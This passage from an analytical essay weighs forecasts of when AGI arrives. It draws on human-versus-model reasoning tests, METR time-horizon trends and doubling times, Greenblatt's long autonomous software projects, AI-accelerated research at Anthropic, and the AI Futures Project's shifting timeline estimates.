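| Best person | 1.29 | 2.30 | 1.80 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.05 | 1.86 | 1.45 |
| Average person | 1.02 | 1.83 | 1.43 |

Leelawat and Griffin estimate that GPT-5 scored at the 98th percentile of human performance. The sample was only five students and 37 questions, so the 95% confidence interval runs from the 86th percentile to the 100th. The interval also depends on the assumptions that these students represent the group they came from and that human scores follow a bell curve.

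GPT-5 gained most of its lead over the best person early in the cases, because it was good at making bold guesses from several slight clues that people tended to miss. By the end, when everyone had all the evidence, the best person was only 0.11 points behind. The two were therefore nearly level at eventually reaching the right answer, which is closer to what Harth means by human ability.

More time might have closed the gap between the average person and GPT-5. People took a median of 59 minutes per case, and those who took 50% longer scored about 0.6 points higher on average, which is nearly the size of the gap. Leelawat and Griffin can't tell whether the extra time caused the better scores or whether the more able students were also more patient. They also suspect that some people made less effort because only the highest scorer on each case received a bonus.

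The conditions weren't entirely equal. People could take notes and go back over what they had read. The models received the full text of every location visited so far, but started afresh each time, without their earlier answers. They may have lost useful conclusions or avoided becoming attached to wrong ones. GPT-4.1 also marked the answers, including its own. On a set of sample answers, it agreed with human markers 87% of the time, almost as often as those markers agreed with one another.

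GPT-5 and GPT-4.1 both did worse relative to people on longer cases. The pattern was similar for the two models, though the evidence was somewhat stronger for GPT-4.1. It appeared even though the cases contained only about 1,900 to 4,000 words, far less than either model can process. The result might seem to support Harth's view that people do comparatively better as problems grow.

But a longer case may contain more descriptions and irrelevant clues without requiring a longer chain of reasoning. In the maze experiments, irrelevant facts sharply reduced models' success without making the route any longer, and the same could have happened here. To separate the two explanations, one could add irrelevant clues to some cases and extra inferences to others, keep the number of words the same, and give both versions to people and models.

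## Whether depth measures support or undercut forecasts of near-term AGI

In February 2025, Harth and his main critic extrapolated the same recent progress to very different dates. In the comments on his post, Harth said that a naive extrapolation gives AGI in around 15 years. The critic measured progress by how long tasks take people, and roughly estimated that AI could do half of the mathematics tasks that take people 30 minutes and that this length was doubling every four to six months. Going from 30 minutes to 64 hours takes seven doublings, or 3.5 years at six months each.

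The critic guessed that AI would start to have drastic effects at 64 hours, but didn't treat that as the arrival of AGI. The critic's median estimate for AGI in a strong sense was about seven years, three times as long as the trend would take to reach 64 hours at four months per doubling. So the critic relied on the trend but allowed a wide margin for whatever it leaves out.

Another commenter doubted the critic's starting figure of one hour for software and suggested 15 minutes. The lower figure puts AI two doublings further back but delays the forecast by only eight to twelve months.

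### Adding steps or doubling them

The assumed growth law matters far more than the starting point:

| Growth in the number of steps | Time from 4 steps to 1,000 |
|---|---|
| One more step a month | 83 years |
| 5.5 more steps a month | 15 years |
| Doubling every 23 months | 15 years |
| Doubling every six months | 4 years |

Harth expected models to gain perhaps one more reliable step every so many months. At one step a month, they would reach 184 steps after 15 years, so that rate is consistent with his 15-year forecast only if AGI needs far fewer than 1,000 steps. Because he never says how many it needs, one can't derive the forecast from his measure.

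Under the pⁿ law, raising the 50% horizon from 4 steps to 1,000 means cutting the error rate per step from about 16% to 0.07%, or nearly eight halvings. If the horizon grew by 5.5 steps a month, the error rate would fall by more than half in the first month and by about 0.5% of its value in the last. The pⁿ law already includes the exponential rise in difficulty that Harth suspected, so that rise isn't by itself a reason to expect slow growth.

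If human time grows with the square of the number of steps, and four steps correspond to 30 minutes, a 64-hour task has about 45 steps. Models that gain one step a month would reach that depth in 3.4 years, almost exactly at the critic's date. If they gain one step every four months, they would take nearly 14 years, which is close to Harth's date.

Harth's definition of AGI requires AI to outperform what a smart person can figure out in ten years, which is a higher bar than 64 hours. At 2,000 working hours a year, ten years is 20,000 hours, or a little over 15 doublings from 30 minutes. Those doublings would take 7.6 years at six months each, or 8.9 years at seven. If an exponential trend lasted that long and held for the kind of work he has in mind, it would refute his "more than ten years" even on his own definition.

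Some commenters thought calendar time was the wrong unit, because AI companies were about to spend as much on the problem in a few years as the field had ever spent. Harth asked which year to start counting from. He accepted neither 1956, when AI research began, nor 2019, when AI first somewhat resembled AGI. The transformer arrived 61 years after 1956, so counting from then, one might expect an equally important insight about thought assessment to take another 61 years. Without a starting year, one can't extrapolate a rate of progress from the field's history.

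### Time horizons since February 2025

METR's first measurements supported the critic's starting figure for software. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released that same February, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes. If the horizon had doubled every six months, it would have reached about four hours a year later. If it had doubled every four months, it would have reached about eight. METR estimates a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026.

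The critic also said they would expect AGI later if, within three to five years, AI couldn't do 70% of the tasks that take good software engineers eight hours. By May 2026, Claude Mythos Preview had a horizon of at least 16 hours. If its success rate falls with task length as steeply as Claude 3.7 Sonnet's did, it succeeds on about 67% of eight-hour tasks. That nearly reaches the 70% threshold after 15 months, although the critic wanted tasks that resemble real engineering jobs more closely than METR's do.

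Estimates of the doubling time have shortened. METR's original estimate was seven months. In August 2025, Greenblatt's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* put it at 185 days for 2024 and 135 days for 2025 up to that point. He later estimated roughly 3.5 months for all of 2025 in Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*. METR calculated 131 days for models released since 2023. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, forecasters lowered their estimates from 5.5 months to between 4 and 4.5.

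| Estimate | Doubling time | Time from 30 minutes to 64 hours |
|---|---|---|
| METR, original | 7 months | 4.1 years |
| Greenblatt, for 2024 | 185 days | 3.5 years |
| METR, since 2023, old tasks | 165 days | 3.2 years |
| METR, since 2023, new tasks | 131 days | 2.5 years |
| AI Futures Project, April 2026 | 4 to 4.5 months | 2.3 to 2.6 years |
| Greenblatt, for all of 2025 | 3.5 months | 2.0 years |

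The choice between them moves the projected date for a 64-hour time horizon by about two years, much less than the choice between linear and exponential growth does. Some of the apparent acceleration also comes from changes in measurement. When METR changed its tasks and test software, its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, which made the trend from GPT-4 to GPT-5 steeper.

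The slope of METR's trend seems robust to errors in the human times. ErnestScribbler (2026) reran METR's analysis in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowing for uncertain human times and for people who failed, and the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. The horizons were less stable. Counting failed human attempts raised them by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would change them by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time could still be wrong if METR gave its harder tasks to stronger people, a possible bias that remains untested, because the human times would then be too short for the longer tasks.

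None of this rules out Harth's growth law yet. If human time grows with the square of the number of steps, the roughly twelvefold rise in time horizon from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Opus 4.6 corresponds to going from 4 steps to 14, or slightly less than one more step a month. The following year is a better test, because another ten steps would bring the horizon to about 35 hours and another twelvefold rise to about 144. METR's series since 2019 fits an exponential better, but much of it predates the models that Harth says do genuine sequential reasoning.

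Some people who accept the fast trend don't expect it to last. *METR Time Horizons: Now 10x/Year* forecasts a slower pace from 2026 or 2027. By then, reinforcement learning would make up a sizable share of spending on computation, so companies could expand it only about as fast as their total computation. The post still presents the current pace as a sign that AGI may be about three years away.

Naam's more basic objection, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, is that benchmarks favour cut-and-dried tasks because software has to score them. He argues that data from inside OpenAI and Google show AI managing much shorter tasks in real work. At 80% success, OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart imply. These are the companies' own figures, and Naam largely leaves out Anthropic because it hasn't published comparable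 data. Earlier that year, Greenblatt estimated that horizons on typical internal tasks at AI companies were two or three times shorter than on METR's tasks, and he didn't think the gap was growing rapidly. A constant factor of three would delay a forecast by only six or seven months, but a growing gap would mean that horizons in real work were lengthening more slowly than on METR's tasks.

Forecasters have both overestimated and underestimated progress. Greenblatt thought horizons might reach eight hours by August 2025, but GPT-5 reached 2 hours and 17 minutes that month. More recent errors have mostly been underestimates. In Planned Obsolescence's *i underestimated ai capabilities again*, a forecaster who now works at METR reports that her January 2026 predictions for software engineering that year felt much too conservative within weeks.

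Cole Wyeth changed his mind about short timelines. Shortly after Harth's post, his *My model of what is going on with LLMs* (2025) argued that language models had produced no novel insight in any science. He later bet Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project that horizons would level off before eight hours. He lost the bet because of Opus 4.6, and said he now considered very short timelines more likely than not. He had already conceded that he underestimated how far chain-of-thought reasoning could scale, but added that language models still hadn't produced very convincing original insights.

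### Whether sequential reasoning was a single trick

Harth gave two or three years for mostly settling whether sequential reasoning is a single trick, a period that ends in early 2028 at the latest. Models passed 1,000 steps within six months if we count steps that the prompt supplies, as in GPT-5's running sum, but Harth meant steps that a model has to find for itself. The best evidence about those comes from long software projects.

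Greenblatt of Redwood Research gave Opus 4.6 two software projects that would take people between 3 and 30 person-years. He wrote one or two hours' worth of guidance and a program that coordinates many copies of the model. By his account, the system completed what looks like 3 to 12 months of useful work, although the code was of low quality and he sometimes had to prompt the model to keep going. He hasn't disclosed the tasks, so outsiders can't check his account. He also cites a compiler (a program that translates code into machine instructions) that Claude wrote almost entirely by itself.

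Greenblatt estimated from results like these that the 50% horizon was between a month and several years on software tasks that are easy and cheap to check and need few new ideas. That is about 20 times as long as on METR's tasks, whereas he had expected it to be four times as long. On these tasks, the model writes tests, runs them, fixes what fails and repeats, so a mistake takes some time to fix but seldom ruins the project.

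Greenblatt thinks error recovery makes progress faster than exponential, because a model that reliably notices and repairs its mistakes can complete tasks of any length. Miranda's two-state model shows how this could happen. Once the chance r of getting back on track at each step exceeds the chance e of going off track, success levels off above 50%, so the 50% horizon is infinite. The 90% horizon may still be short. With e = 1% and r = 2%, success falls below 90% after about 12 steps and eventually levels off at 67%.

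Greenblatt also puts the 90% horizon on these tasks far below the 50% horizon, at perhaps hours or days. But he thinks the difference comes mostly from some tasks being harder for AI than others, and only secondarily from chance failures on the same task. If so, the two-state model can't be the whole explanation.

It is doubtful whether a year of such work contains a long chain in Harth's sense. Greenblatt observes that a lot of software consists of many different tasks. Many of these can be done in parallel, so the amount of work may grow a thousandfold while the longest chain of dependent steps grows much less. This way of working is less suited to software that is harder to build piece by piece, such as distributed systems.

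His test on a hard problem in AI research supports the same conclusion. Results were again easy to check, but the problem was already well optimised and progress depended on good ideas. He tentatively estimates that the system made between a few days' and a little over a week's progress, and it spent most of its time on small adjustments. So the single-trick view has held up best in a narrower form. The trick is to keep checking and repairing, and it works on tasks where there is a good way to check results and the work can be improved gradually.

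However, external checks don't explain all the gains. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* reports large gains on serial puzzles even though the model had to answer immediately and so couldn't run tests.

### Work that is hard to check

Before these results came in, Harth had suggested testing whether language models can tell which views on a non-formal topic make more sense, rather than whether they have generated novel insights. He thought this would be easier to measure and would probably depend on a closely related ability.

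METR has since tried something very similar. In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported new measurements of publicly available models. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review, some abilities are still growing exponentially. But the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. METR also asked them to design new tests for AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful.

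This is good evidence for Harth's view that hard-to-check reasoning is a separate problem. It doesn't show how long the problem will last, because a single round of measurements can't give a rate of growth. Greenblatt does offer a rate. He thinks that AI has poor taste and judgment in many fields, that progress there comes mostly from pretraining (the initial training on huge amounts of text), and that pretraining advances perhaps two to three times more slowly than AI as a whole. If horizons on such work doubled every 8 to 12 months instead of every four, seven doublings would take between 4.7 and 7 years. That is slower than the software trend but well short of Harth's 15 years.

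Judgment may also be improving faster than this. The AI Futures Project cites preliminary results from P-Zero Research in which Claude Opus 5 matched human experts in research taste. But these tests use tasks with verifiable answers, so they have the same limitation as the software results.

Mathematics is harder to classify. Harth told his critic that mathematics problems belong to the easiest of his three categories. Rodriguez mentions in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI* that AI helped settle a problem in 2026 that had been open for 87 years. A proof is easier to check than a philosophical view, but finding it may require a new concept, so it could fall under both type A and type C. Whether the 2026 result counts against Harth depends on how much of the work the AI did and whether it introduced an idea that nobody had supplied.

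A commenter had earlier asked Wyeth what he would think if an AI became the main contributor to a paper in pure mathematics or theoretical physics. Wyeth answered that a correct and reasonably novel paper would completely change his mind. He had also said that he didn't see language models managing a project that would take a mediocre employee a week or a month. They appear to have managed such projects in Greenblatt's work, at least where software can check the results.

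*Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (2025) quotes Beren Millidge, who points out that AI companies have spent billions of dollars on doctors and other experts who write questions and demonstrate how to answer them. He compares this to the expert systems of earlier decades, in which programmers wrote down specialists' rules by hand, and says it moved him slightly toward longer timelines. If models need new examples for each field, their benchmark scores in one field can rise quickly without showing that they could master an unfamiliar one during a long project. Greenblatt similarly found that his system wasn't very good at using advice as it went along.

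Hard problems require the missing abilities, which creates an incentive for them to develop, but other conditions must also be met. When someone argued from the incentive alone that the ability to find novel problems would appear, Harth objected that the same reasoning predicts telepathy, which would be very useful to animals in social situations but hasn't evolved. For the missing abilities, there is also some evidence from training, which has already produced the ability to check and backtrack in written reasoning.

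### When AI speeds up AI research

AI may bring AGI closer without Harth's long chains, by helping people do the research faster. METR studied this at Anthropic for 11 weeks and found that benchmark scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*. Faster growth in training computation didn't cause the acceleration. People still direct the research, and much of the acceleration comes from their use of AI as an assistant.

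Rodriguez reports that METR estimates the overall speed-up at about a factor of two, with a range from 1.3 to 3, and attributes about 80% of it to AI. Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind the 80%. Anthropic staff told METR that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive on average, but that figure comes from informal polls and interviews and is clearly much larger than the effect on the company's overall progress.

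In February 2025, Harth's critic gave a 25% chance that AI would double the speed of AI research by June 2027 and a 50% chance that it would by January 2031. Anthropic seems to have come close to doubling its speed by October 2026. If all the research that Harth expected to take 15 years went twice as fast from the start, it would take 7.5 years, even though AGI would require the same number of steps. However, benchmarks may overstate progress in that research because they measure the kinds of progress that are easiest to check.

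Zvi writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that, on a naive extrapolation, AI could be designing its successors without people in less than a year. He notes that Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, and that the study led many people to shorten their timelines. The extrapolation assumes that no part of the process depends on the judgment that METR found lacking in its other tests.

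### How current forecasts use horizons

The AI Futures Project originally built its forecasts on METR's horizons. Its first milestone is the Automated Coder, an AI so useful that an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The forecasters chose the horizon such a system would need and calculated when the trend would reach it.

The required horizon is largely a matter of opinion. In April 2026, Kokotajlo lowered his requirement from three years to one year at 80% success because Opus 4.6 had impressed him. At four months per doubling, this change alone brings the milestone about six months closer. Together with the faster trend, it moved his median from late 2029 to mid-2028. His colleague Eli Lifland's median moved from early 2032 to mid-2030.

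By August, the AI Futures Project said this method had "huge weaknesses". It isn't clear which horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, or even whether any finite one does, and people disagree strongly about how much the trend will accelerate. The group now gives the most weight to coding uplift, which is how many times faster AI makes a company's software engineers, and also uses AI companies' revenue.

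In the simplest version of the uplift method, uplift minus one grows exponentially. Kokotajlo's median estimates are that uplift was 2 in August 2026, that uplift minus one doubles every five months, and that an Automated Coder corresponds to an uplift of 20. Uplift minus one would then have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so the Automated Coder would arrive in spring 2028. He took his growth rate partly from surveys of Anthropic's employees, who may overestimate how much AI helps them.

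All three methods gave similar dates. The group found this somewhat encouraging, but acknowledged that the forecasters might have unconsciously chosen figures that confirmed their existing views. Its forecasts also assume that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, so a pause or new regulation would delay the actual dates.

Automated coding is a much lower bar than AGI, which the AI Futures Project defines as an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. In early 2026, Redwood Research's Greenblatt nearly doubled his probability that AI would fully automate AI research by the end of 2028, from around 15% to a bit below 30%. His median was early 2031 for a slightly weaker milestone, the point at which a leading AI company would be better off firing all its human researchers and programmers than going back to the AI of 2020.

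Greenblatt's median for AI that matches top experts at nearly everything was about three and a half years later, in the second half of 2034. Harth's ten-year period ends in February 2035. Greenblatt therefore gave only slightly better than even odds that AGI in this sense would arrive before then, even though he had seen AI do months of software work and had shortened his timelines because of it. He made this forecast before METR's study of Anthropic.
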